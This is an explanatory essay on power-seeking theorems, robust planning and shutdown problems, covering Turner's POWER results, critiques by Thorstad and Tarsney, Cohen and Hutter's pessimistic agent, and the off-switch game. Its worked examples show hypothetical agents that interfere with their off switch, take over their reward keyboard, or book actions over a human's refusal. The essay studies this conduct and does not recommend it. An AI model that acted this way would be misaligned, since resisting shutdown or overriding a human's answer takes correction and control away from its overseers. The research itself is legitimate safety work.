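Chen and colleagues also measured how close a robot arm came to its joint limits while opening a drawer under physical conditions outside its training range. PPO with domain randomisation and SPiDR, a method that also penalises uncertain safety outcomes, both succeeded 99.6% of the time. But SPiDR kept the safety cost for joint strain within budget in 84% of episodes, while PPO with domain randomisation never did. Robust task performance did not come with a safety margin, and the agent that kept one had been trained with an explicit safety cost.

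### What the experiments leave unmeasured

Two other studies come closer to testing whether agents retreat to safe or familiar states. *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (2026) trains agents on recorded data against a worst-case model, and its method had the best average score of those compared on D4RL, a standard benchmark. The paper also tracks how uncertain the model is about the states and actions the agent encounters. This can reveal a preference for well-understood states, but not whether many other states can be reached from them.

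*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on a small grid with a good exit beside a bad one, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. The best policy takes a longer, safer route when slips are common. The agent chose the best action in 93.6% of states on average over a range of slip probabilities and step costs, compared with 86.7% for an earlier method. But the experimenters told the agent the true slip probability, so it was adapting to a known risk. It was also trained for good average performance, not for the worst case.

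The clearest retreat described so far is still the one-legged hopper that learned to stand still, but it did not train against an adversary.

None of the studies described here measured reachable options or POWER. A suitable test could use a grid small enough to calculate both exactly, with a hub, a narrow branch and a refuge the agent can never leave. Experimenters would train agents with the same rewards on the nominal kernel, on the average over an uncertainty set and on the set's worst case. For each state the agents visit, they would record how many end states the agent could guarantee reaching, how many were merely possible, and the distance to the nearest hazard. They would also calculate POWER with both ordinary and robust values.

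The test would need to vary what the adversary can do. The earlier calculations predict that worst-case agents will favour the hub if the adversary can close one exit anywhere, and will often favour the narrow branch if it can divert them only at the hub. The test should also let some agents, but not others, see a closure before choosing an exit. Otherwise, an agent that keeps exits available to react to closures could look the same as one that picks its route at random.

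## Power-seeking theorems when the dynamics are uncertain

With known dynamics, a planner prefers the hub to the narrow branch for most reward draws, because the hub leads to more end states. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result. Its theorems are the best-known formal support for the idea that capable agents would seek power whatever their goals. The theorems allow random transitions but assume a single known kernel.

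### What POWER measures

Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state s as

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V*(s, R) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function drawn from some distribution, and V*(s, R) is the best expected discounted reward from s under R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

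If every state's reward is independent and uniform on [0, 1], a state the agent can never leave has POWER 1/2, and the hub with k exits has POWER k/(k + 1). POWER also depends on how freely the agent can use its options. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay where it is or visit a neighbouring state, from which it must return immediately. With γ = 0.99, its POWER is about 0.58. If it could also stay in the neighbouring state, its POWER would be 0.67.

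POWER is an average, so a few reward functions with large gains can raise it a lot. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. They therefore prove separate results about POWER and about which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

### Swapping rewards

The proofs describe each policy by its visit distribution, the expected discounted number of visits to each state. The policy's value is the sum, over all states, of these visits times the state's reward. The larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every visit distribution available on the smaller branch into one available on the larger.

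Let N(R) and H(R) be the best values on the narrow branch and at the hub under reward function R. Let R′ be the reward function that results from swapping the rewards of the matching states. If R favours the narrow branch, then

H(R′) ≥ N(R) > H(R) ≥ N(R′)

The first inequality holds because, after the swap, the copy at the hub offers everything that the narrow branch offered before. The last holds because the narrow branch now offers only what the copy offered before. So R′ favours the hub. Different reward functions have different swapped versions, so at least as many permutations of any reward function favour the hub as favour the narrow branch. Turner and colleagues call the set of all permutations of a reward function its orbit.

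For example, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 to the narrow branch's one end state and the hub's three. The highest reward is at the hub in 18 of them and on the narrow branch in 6, a ratio of 3 to 1, because the narrow branch's end state can swap rewards with any of the hub's three. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that if the larger branch contains n suitable copies of the smaller one, the ratio is at least n to 1.

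If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, only the places where it can end up need to match, and the routes to them can differ. In Pac-Man, moving into a nearby ghost leads to one "game over" state, while escaping leaves thousands of other outcomes available. Most reward functions over these outcomes therefore favour escaping, even though few resemble the game's score.

Random transitions make exact copies harder to find. If the hub's exits fail 10% of the time and the narrow branch's exit never fails, no relabelling can match the branch's exit to one of the hub's, because relabelling doesn't change the probabilities. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make their condition hard to satisfy.

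### Agents that do not optimise

Turner and Tadepalli extend the argument to agents that are not optimal. A decision procedure is retargetable from outcomes A to outcomes B if some permutation of its parameters, such as a swap of rewards, makes it favour B whenever it previously favoured A. The same counting argument then applies.

Many procedures qualify, including satisficing, in which the agent picks at random among the outcomes above some threshold, and choosing at random with a higher probability for better outcomes. An agent that minimises utility also qualifies, because the worst outcome, like the best, is more often in the larger set. A procedure that always picks the same outcome does not qualify.

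An agent also has to be competent enough to respond to its rewards. Turner and Tadepalli note that DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, could not learn to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no change to the rewards could send it elsewhere. They expect better algorithms to be more retargetable.

Worst-case planning can also stop an agent from being retargetable. In the earlier example where a diversion at the hub was far worse than any end state, the planner chose the narrow branch for every draw, so swapping the end states' rewards would never send it to the hub.

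### A derivation for worst-case planners

No published theorem seems to extend the counting argument to uncertainty sets. The closest work is *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), which examines whether a given agent that does not seek power in one environment also avoids seeking it in a similar one. One of its measures of similarity is a bisimulation metric, which treats situations as close if they give similar rewards and lead to similar situations. The paper does not address which policy a worst-case planner would choose.

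The following derivation is not a published theorem. It adapts Turner and colleagues' argument to robust values.

1. Each kernel in the uncertainty set gives a policy π its own visit distribution. Let F(π) be the set of all of them. The robust value of π under R is the lowest value that any distribution in F(π) gives.
2. Let N(R) and H(R) now be the best robust values on the narrow branch and at the hub.
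3. Suppose every policy π on the narrow branch has a counterpart π′ at the hub, such that every distribution in F(π′) is a relabelled member of F(π). The adversary then has no way to hurt the counterpart that it lacked against the original.
4. After the swap, the counterpart of the best narrow policy has a worst case at least as good as the original had before. So H(R′) ≥ N(R). Exchanging R and R′ gives H(R) ≥ N(R′).
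5. If R favours the narrow branch, these inequalities again give H(R′) ≥ N(R) > H(R) ≥ N(R′). The robust planner is therefore retargetable from the narrow branch to the hub, and Turner and Tadepalli's counting result applies.

Step 3 holds if three conditions are met. First, the uncertainty set is rectangular across state-action pairs, so we can match the adversary's choices one pair at a time. Second, the swap leaves the uncertainty unchanged, meaning that relabelling the adversary's choices on the narrow branch gives exactly the choices it has in the copy. Third, the agent can enter the copy as quickly as the original, with no extra exposure to the adversary on the way.

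Without rectangularity, a shared limit on the adversary can affect matching transitions differently. For example, the adversary might have a limited number of closures that it can use at the hub but not on the narrow branch. Rectangularity also means that the planner gains nothing by choosing between the branches at random, so it makes sense to ask which one it prefers.

A contamination set of the same size everywhere and a KL ball around deterministic transitions both satisfy all three conditions, so the hub's share of draws stayed at its full value, k/(k + 1), in both cases. Additional ambiguity on the narrow branch alone does not weaken the argument, since it only lowers N.

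### When the hub is more ambiguous

The argument fails at the first inequality, H(R′) ≥ N(R), if the adversary can divert the agent at the hub but not on the narrow branch. Suppose it can divert the agent to a state worth 0 with probability 0.4. If the narrow branch's reward is 0.9 and the best reward through the hub is 0.7, the narrow branch is worth 0.9 and the hub is worth 0.42. After we swap the two rewards, the narrow branch is still worth more, at 0.7 compared with 0.54.

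Among the 24 arrangements of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the hub now wins only in the 6 where the narrow branch has 0.2. This reverses the 3 to 1 ratio in the hub's favour. Over uniform draws, the same adversary cut the hub's share from 75% to 45%.

A known 40% chance of diversion would have the same effect on an ordinary planner. But a robust planner behaves this way even if its nominal kernel contains no diversions, as long as its uncertainty set allows them.

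These figures are based on fixing the diversion state's reward at 0 and permuting only the others, whereas Turner and colleagues permute rewards over all states. If the diversion state's reward is also uniform on [0, 1], the adversary diverts the agent only when that reward is lower than the hub's best reward. The hub is then better for 63% of draws, and it remains better for most draws until the diversion probability exceeds 5/6. The reversal therefore depends partly on assuming that diversion counts as a failure under every goal. This is plausible if diversion destroys the agent, but less so if it only leaves the agent in a different room.

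The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. If the adversary can close b exits at the hub, the agent cannot guarantee reaching any particular end state, so step 3 fails. But the hub is still the better choice in (k − b)/(k + 1) of draws, which is at least half whenever k is at least 2b + 1. With one closure, the hub is better in half of draws when it has three exits and in more than half when it has four.

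### More exits, less data about each

Larger branches may often be more ambiguous in practice, because the same amount of data must cover more transitions. Suppose a planner has tried each branch the same number of times, spread its trials at the hub evenly over the exits, and never seen a failure. For each exit, it guards against the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) after n trials of that exit. A failure leads to a state worth 0. The table shows how often the hub is better when rewards are uniform.

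| Trials of each branch | 3 exits | 10 exits | 100 exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 69% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 88% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 91% | 96% |

With 100 trials, the planner has tried each exit of the largest hub only once and can't rule out a failure rate of 95%. With 10,000 trials, it favours that hub almost as often as an ordinary planner would. A robust planner might therefore avoid large, unfamiliar sets of options at first and seek them out as it learns more.

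The result depends on treating every exit separately, as a rectangular set does. If the exits were known to be alike, a planner could pool its trials across them and would have the same failure limit for both branches. The hub's share would then be k/(k + 1) again, even with little data.

### A robust version of POWER

Replacing the best value in the POWER formula with the best robust value gives

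robust POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of V(s, R, π, P) − R(s) ]

where V(s, R, π, P) is the expected discounted reward of policy π from s under kernel P. The adversary chooses its kernel after seeing the reward function. At a hub with three exits and one closure, it closes the best exit each time, and the hub's robust POWER is 0.5. If it had to close the same exit for every reward function, the average would be 0.67.

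The next table gives robust POWER for uniform rewards.

| Adversary's power | Hub with 3 exits | Narrow branch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Divert the agent at the hub, probability 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Close one exit at the hub | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Close one exit anywhere | 0.5 | 0 |

If the nominal kernel contains no failures, ordinary POWER is 0.75 for the hub and 0.5 for the narrow branch in every row. Robust POWER reverses this ranking in the second row and makes it much stronger in the last.

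The tie in the third row depends on the distribution of rewards. Suppose each end state is worth 1 or 0. If only 10% of end states are worth 1, the second-best of the hub's three is worth 0.03 on average, and the narrow branch is worth 0.1. If 90% are worth 1, the averages are 0.97 and 0.9, so the hub's robust POWER is higher. Ordinary POWER ranks the hub higher in both cases, because the best of three independent draws has a higher average than a single draw.

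Under some uncertainty sets, all states have nearly the same robust POWER. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and 10% contamination at every step, no two states can differ in robust POWER by more than about 0.08. This bound goes to zero as γ approaches 1, while the gap in ordinary POWER between the hub and the narrow branch stays at 0.25. A planner might still prefer the better-connected state under contamination, but it would give up little to reach it.

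An agent that does not yet know its goal has a direct reason to seek POWER. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, studies a game in which a human tells an AI its objective after a delay. Until then, the AI maximises its expected performance over the plausible objectives. If it will learn the objective on its next step, it ranks the states it could move to by their average optimal value, which is close to ranking them by POWER. If it also plans for the worst-case dynamics, it uses robust values instead.

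A reader's comment on the post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* suggests that uncertainty makes powerful states useful even to an agent with one fixed goal, just as savings help a person deal with unforeseen events. As the hub example showed, this holds for closures the agent can see, but not for diversion.

### Does "most reward functions" describe trained agents?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these theorems do not support the conclusion that AI is likely to disempower humanity. One objection is that the theorems show only that most reward functions favour keeping options open, while the argument for catastrophe requires agents that would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. An agent that wants to save the whales, for example, could want to be in a good position to do so. The derivation for robust planners does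 not close this gap.

Thorstad's other main objection is that we learn little about any real agent by permuting its rewards. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values would make robbery attractive, but the person could not easily have ended up with those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations that favour crime without making the person much more likely to commit a crime. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, who will not choose rewards at random.

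Turner and colleagues give every permutation equal weight in their count, but they concede that some are more likely than others because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

With known dynamics, k reward functions favour a hub with k exits for every one that favours the narrow branch. If training makes each reward function that favours the narrow branch c times as likely as each one that favours the hub, the odds that the agent goes to the hub become k to c. With c = 10, the agent goes to a hub with 3 exits 23% of the time and to one with 100 exits 91% of the time. Thorstad's example suggests that c grows with the number of bad options, because a good upbringing rules them out together. The theorems predict power-seeking only if c grows more slowly than k, and they include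 nothing about training that could show whether it does.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider the set of goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of them. Under some simplifying assumptions, they show that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that this replaces the assumption that the agent is optimal with an assumption about which goals it could have after training, and that the result is analytic, not experimental.

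Their approach suggests that power-seeking is most likely in unfamiliar situations, where past rewards constrain the agent's goal least. But the agent also has the least data about the dynamics in these situations, so a worst-case planner may be most cautious there, unless it can apply what it learned about the dynamics in other situations.

It is also unclear whether trained agents pursue their reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli caution that rewards modify a network during training but do not necessarily become its goal. For a trained agent, retargetability is therefore a property of the training process, and depends on whether training with different rewards would produce different behavior.

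Thorstad also cites language models as evidence that trained systems have some moral understanding. When told to imagine being a superintelligent computer trying to cure cancer as quickly as possible, GPT-4o rejected giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is some evidence against treating a model's goals as random permutations, but an answer to a hypothetical is weak evidence of how an agent would act during a long task.

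### A more limited defence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a weaker claim with fewer assumptions about the agent's goals. The agent moves through a finite decision tree with known probabilities and maximises expected utility over the final outcomes. Its utility function is random, with no outcome favoured in advance. One position gives more power than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes).

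If position A offers every lottery that position B does and some more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose A. If A also lets the agent shift the probabilities in each of B's lotteries slightly in any direction, the agent chooses A with probability 1 and would even accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

However, Tarsney proves that many positions cannot be compared in this way. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 1/3. In the other, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position because it can avoid that outcome. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. As with the second-best exit at the hub, the choice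 depends on the agent's goals, so no measure of power can predict it without information about which kind of goal is more common.

Tarsney finds that the case for power-seeking is strongest for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is attractive under nearly every goal, unless the alternative is already very good or gaining the power requires a large sacrifice. The result is much less informative about a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random.

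Part of this still holds under worst-case planning. An additional option never lowers the robust value if the adversary's other choices stay the same, so the agent still has no reason to refuse it. But Tarsney also uses an argument closely related to Good's theorem to treat gathering information as a way of gaining power, and the coin example showed that some worst-case planners would pay to avoid free information.

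A worst-case planner also judges an attempt to gain near-absolute power by the lowest probability of success in its uncertainty set. If the planner has no record of similar attempts, it may be unable to rule out a probability close to zero. It would then decline a gamble that an expected-utility maximiser with the same best estimate would accept.

### What counts as a state

The counting argument depends on how many states the model contains, and Thorstad uses this to construct a counterexample. It replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. Inside it, the agent can move freely between harmless activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything outside, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in.

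Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorem two unattractive replies. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make them harmless. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same. But then the number of states doesn't matter, which undermines the original argument that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state.

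Turner's post *MDPs are not subjective* argues that the agent's implementation and the task's dynamics determine the model, so we can't divide up states however we like. This addresses a related worry that a critic could claim one state is really a million similar states, or redraw the environment as an evenly branching tree in which every state has equal POWER.

This is a good reply to arbitrary redescription, but it doesn't answer Thorstad, since designers could build Dreamland and give the agent a separate representation of each state in it. How much these states count depends on whether the agent's possible goals vary independently across them. If training tends to produce goals that value all sheep-counting alike, a thousand kinds of it count for little more than one. The theorems don't establish whether goals vary independently across states, either in Dreamland or outside it.

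For a robust planner, splitting states also affects the uncertainty set. Suppose a designer splits the hub's 3 exits into 100, each with its own end state and reward, but collects no trials beyond the original 100. An ordinary planner that uses the nominal kernel now favours the hub for 99% of draws, up from 75%. A robust planner that treats each exit separately favours it for 5%, down from 71%.

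## Shutdown and deference under worst-case planning

A shutdown usually ends an agent's options, so an agent with a task to finish may have a reason to resist one. Worst-case planning can strengthen or weaken that reason, depending on whether the agent is more uncertain about what its overseer will do or about what will happen if it resists.

### A shutdown example

Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 to an agent and failing is worth 0. If the agent leaves its off switch alone, it estimates a 0.1 probability that the overseer will shut it down before it finishes, but the probability could be as high as 0.3. If it interferes with the switch, it estimates a 0.95 probability of finishing, but the probability could be as low as q.

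An expected-value agent interferes because 0.95 exceeds 0.9, whereas a robust agent interferes only if q exceeds 0.7. The table shows the effect of varying each of the two kinds of ambiguity separately.

| Chance of shutdown | Chance that interference works | Worst case if it complies | Worst case if it interferes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Interfere |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.95 | Interfere |
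| 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Comply |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.85 | Comply |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.8 to 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Interfere |

Ambiguity about the overseer alone raises the agent's gain from interfering to 0.25, up from 0.05. In the last two rows, the agent would comply if it planned with its best estimates, but it interferes when it plans for the worst case.

The result also depends on the value assigned to failed interference. If that value were −1, the expected-value agent would be indifferent and the robust agent would interfere only if q exceeded 0.85.

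An agent usually has more experience of being overseen than of interfering, which favours compliance. But a few successful trials of interfering may be enough to reverse this. Suppose the agent uses 95% confidence limits and has interfered nine times in a test environment without a failure. Its lower limit for q is then about 0.72, which is enough if the chance of shutdown could be 0.3. If it knew that the chance was 0.1, it would need 29 such trials, so a predictable overseer gives a robust agent less reason to resist.

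### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that in effect sets q to zero for anything that has never happened before. The agent considers a countable set of world-models, each of which gives the probability of every observation and reward after any history of actions and observations. It also has a mentor, either a human or a policy that the agent's designers already trust.

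1. It updates its probabilities for the world-models by Bayes' rule, and does the same for a set of models of the mentor.
2. It ranks the world-models by probability and takes them from the top until their total probability exceeds a chosen number β.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest expected discounted reward over those models is highest. Call this reward the pessimistic value.
4. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its beliefs and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. If the answer exceeds the pessimistic value plus a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor picks the next action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

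The agent needs the mentor because pessimism discourages exploration. Without one, it might never learn that an action it avoids is harmless.

The next table gives an agent's beliefs about interfering with its off switch.

| World-model | Probability | Value of complying | Value of interfering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer is easy to evade | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| The overseer is strict | 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
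| Interference ends all reward | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0 |

If β is below 0.9, the agent uses only the top model and favours interfering. A Bayesian agent that averages over all three models also favours interfering, which is worth 0.895 on average, while complying is worth 0.884. With β = 0.95, the agent includes the strict overseer and prefers to comply, because the worst-case value is 0.7 for complying and 0.5 for interfering. With β = 0.99, it includes all three models, and the worst-case value of interfering falls to zero.

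### Performance and precedent

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability that the agent asks the mentor approaches zero. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. However high β is, the agent eventually chooses the better action more than half the time, so it does more than imitate the mentor.

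This result compares the agent's policy with the mentor's from whatever situation the agent has reached. If an early mistake had left only bad outcomes, the mentor would do badly from there too, so proving that the agent is safe requires a separate theorem.

The safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened, such as someone disabling the off switch. It bounds the probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time:

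probability ≤ (1 − β) / w(E)

Here w(E) is the prior probability of a doctored copy of the true world-model, one that gives zero reward forever once E happens. Until then, the two models make identical predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the doctored copy stays among the models the agent considers, and causing E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then takes some other action with a positive pessimistic value, or defers to the mentor if no such action exists.

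Nobody has to tell the agent that E is bad, or even describe E to it. Cohen and Hutter also show that, as β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action that the mentor would never take. The result requires the agent's model class to be rich enough to detect such actions.

Cohen and Hutter suggest informally that pessimism would discourage an agent from seizing control of its own reward. If an operator types in the agent's reward at a keyboard, the agent may be unsure whether its reward is whatever someone types or the operator's actual satisfaction. A Bayesian agent could gain by taking over the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent would evaluate the takeover as if the operator's satisfaction were the true reward, and would presumably give it a low value. Cohen and Hutter do not claim that this argument settles the matter.

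### Testing the assumptions

The bound is weak unless β is extremely close to 1. If the doctored copy has a prior probability of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999. At β = 0.95, the theorem guarantees nothing unless that prior probability is above 5%. Cohen and Hutter point out that having the mentor choose every action at first would make the true model more probable, but this cannot change the ratio between the probabilities of the true model and its doctored copy. If describing E takes 20 extra bits and each bit halves a model's prior probability, the copy never has more than about a millionth of the true model's weight.

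An agent with such a high β also has to consider many strange models, including one in which all reward stops at step one million. At that step every policy has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent asks the mentor. The theorem about asking guarantees only that such requests eventually become rare, with no bound on how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter explain that regret bounds are impossible in general environments because some mistakes are irreversible.

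Both theorems assume that the true world-model is among those the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter consider this assumption harmless if the agent considers every computable model. However, a computer inside the world can't run an exact model of the whole world, and this difficulty motivates infra-Bayesianism. Cohen and Hutter offer no tractable algorithm for a powerful agent, and hope that approximations will preserve the results. They may not, because an approximation that saved time by dropping unlikely models would probably drop the doctored copies, on which the safety proof depends.

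The agent's actual rewards must also stay above some positive minimum, so that zero represents an outcome worse than any it experiences. Designers could rescale the rewards to meet this condition. Because an agent in this framework never stops receiving rewards, a shutdown would have to count as a period of low but positive reward.

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. If no overseer has ever shut the agent down, allowing a shutdown for the first time may be as unprecedented as preventing one. If every available action is unprecedented in some way, the agent asks its mentor, which seems acceptable. But the agent might also avoid reporting a fault if it had never reported one before.

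Conversely, if the mentor once disables the switch for maintenance, the theorem no longer covers the event "someone disables the switch". It still covers "someone disables the switch against the overseer's wishes", but this event takes longer to describe, so the doctored copy has a lower prior probability and the agent needs a higher β.

### Later work on cautious agents

A companion paper, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), describes an agent that has a mentor but is not pessimistic. The agent maximises expected reward, lets the mentor guide its exploration, and learns to get at least as much reward as the mentor.

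Developers of language models often use a simpler safeguard, penalising the model during reinforcement learning for its KL divergence from a base policy trained to predict what people write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this penalty offers little protection in new situations if the base policy is a Bayesian imitator of trusted people.

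The proof again uses doctored models, this time of the people being imitated. One such model matches all their past behaviour but switches to maximising reward after some unprecedented event. The data can't rule this model out, so the imitator gives the reward-maximising behaviour a small probability, which reinforcement learning can then amplify. The total KL penalty for doing so depends mainly on how simple the event and the agent's goal are to describe, and does not grow with the length of the agent's life. More training data helps only as simple events stop being unprecedented, which happens extremely slowly. Cohen and Hutter's agent is restrained because it takes the worst case over doctored models, whereas this agent's imitator averages over them, which lets the agent exploit the small probability of reward-maximising behaviour.

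Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned an agent against the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The base model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the agent exploited this, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic. They propose replacing the base model with an imitator that asks for help when uncertain. This would avoid the problem in theory, but it is intractable, so they could not test it.

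In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter's agent presumably avoids this dilemma because its prior gives the true world and the true mentor positive probability. Plaut and colleagues avoid it by assuming that the mentor's policy comes from a class that an algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. Under this assumption, their algorithm's regret and its rate of asking both approach zero as the time horizon grows.

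*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the idea to agents that act alone in familiar states and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. A state counts as familiar if it is close to relevant states the agent has already asked about. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, so small risks compound. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. Its total regret must therefore shrink toward zero, whereas ordinary learning theory only requires total regret to grow slowly.

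Pessimism about rewards is already practical in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model estimates which answers people would prefer and may overrate unusual ones. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic. Policies trained on the ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one, while those trained on the pessimistic model did better without it. This supports using pessimism to protect against reward errors, but the experiment did not involve uncertain dynamics.

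### The off-switch game

In the shutdown example, the agent knows its objective and the overseer is an obstacle to achieving it. Hadfield-Menell and co-authors proposed a different design in 2017, in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences but is unsure what they are. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes their off-switch game, in which the robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. The action has utility U for the human, and switching off has utility 0.

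If the human approves the action exactly when U is at least 0, deferring yields the larger of U and 0. The expected value of this payoff is at least 0 and at least the expected value of U, so a robot that maximises expected utility always does at least as well by deferring. It does strictly better if it thinks U could be either positive or negative.

In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her, U, is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6 and gains 30 on average when she does, so asking is worth 18. If Rob is more confident and the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5.

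This result does not require expected utility. Whatever U turns out to be, the larger of U and 0 is at least as good as either, so deferring is at least as good as the alternatives under every prior. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore has no reason to refuse to defer, as long as Alice makes no mistakes.

### Errors and ambiguity

Neth objects that a robot can't be certain of learning what people actually prefer. Rob might mishear Alice's answer, and Alice might lie or deceive herself. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, whatever her preference, then deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε for the range from −10 to 90. Rob therefore books without asking if ε exceeds about 1.2%. Rob would still be willing to hear her answer, since free information can't hurt an expected-utility maximiser, but wanting to learn her preference doesn't mean that it would defer to her. With ε at 2%, it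 would book even if she said no.

Neth also argues that some robots would not want to learn. As the coin example showed, agents averse to ambiguity can prefer to avoid free information. The same can happen in the hotel example. Suppose Rob knows only that ε lies between 0 and 5%. After Alice says no, the expected value of booking could be anywhere from −5 to 11, so Rob, planning for the worst case, declines to book. Before asking, Rob can foresee that it will follow her answer. Following it is worth only 38.45 in the worst case, while booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob would give up as much as 1.55 in expected value to avoid hearing from her. If Rob instead chose a complete plan in advance and kept to it, it would be willing to listen, but it would book whatever she said.

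Ambiguity about Alice's preferences can have the opposite effect. In the table, booking is worth 45 on average if she likes the hotel and −5 if she doesn't, as in the example with the range from −10 to 90.

| Chance that Alice likes the hotel | Chance that her answer is wrong | Worst case if Rob books | Worst case if Rob defers | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 40 | 40.09 | Defer |
| 0.9 | 0 to 5% | 40 | 38.45 | Book |
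| 0.9 | 2% | 40 | 39.68 | Book |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 2% | 25 | 26.42 | Defer |

A worst-case robot therefore defers more if it doubts its knowledge of what people want, and less if it doubts their answers.

Even an expected-utility maximiser may refuse to learn if it is not certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is NP-hard, and any physical system can malfunction, so Neth thinks a sophisticated robot would have such doubts.

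One objection is that a robot shouldn't always defer to someone who makes mistakes. Neth accepts that refusing to defer can be rational given the robot's prior. But the game was supposed to keep people safe without anyone having to specify the right reward function, and specifying the right prior over human preferences is probably just as hard. Another objection is that designers could avoid building ambiguity-averse robots. Neth answers that many people are ambiguity-averse themselves and may want their assistants to act accordingly. Neth also doesn't accept that failures to defer would be rare enough to ignore, since a single one could be irreversible and people often send misleading signals.

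### Noisy and incomparable preferences

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) includes human error in its model. The human first tells the robot some of her preferences, and the robot uses them to estimate her utility function. The robot then acts, does nothing or defers to her. Her choices include random noise, so she sometimes picks the worse of two similar options.

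| | Robot certain of her utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human makes no errors | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human makes errors | Deferring is never optimal | Depends on the errors and the uncertainty |

Uncertainty is necessary for a robot to defer to a fallible human, but not sufficient. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, a robot that used only its best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, even with rough approximations to Bayes' rule. If communicating reduces utility, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a human who makes no errors.

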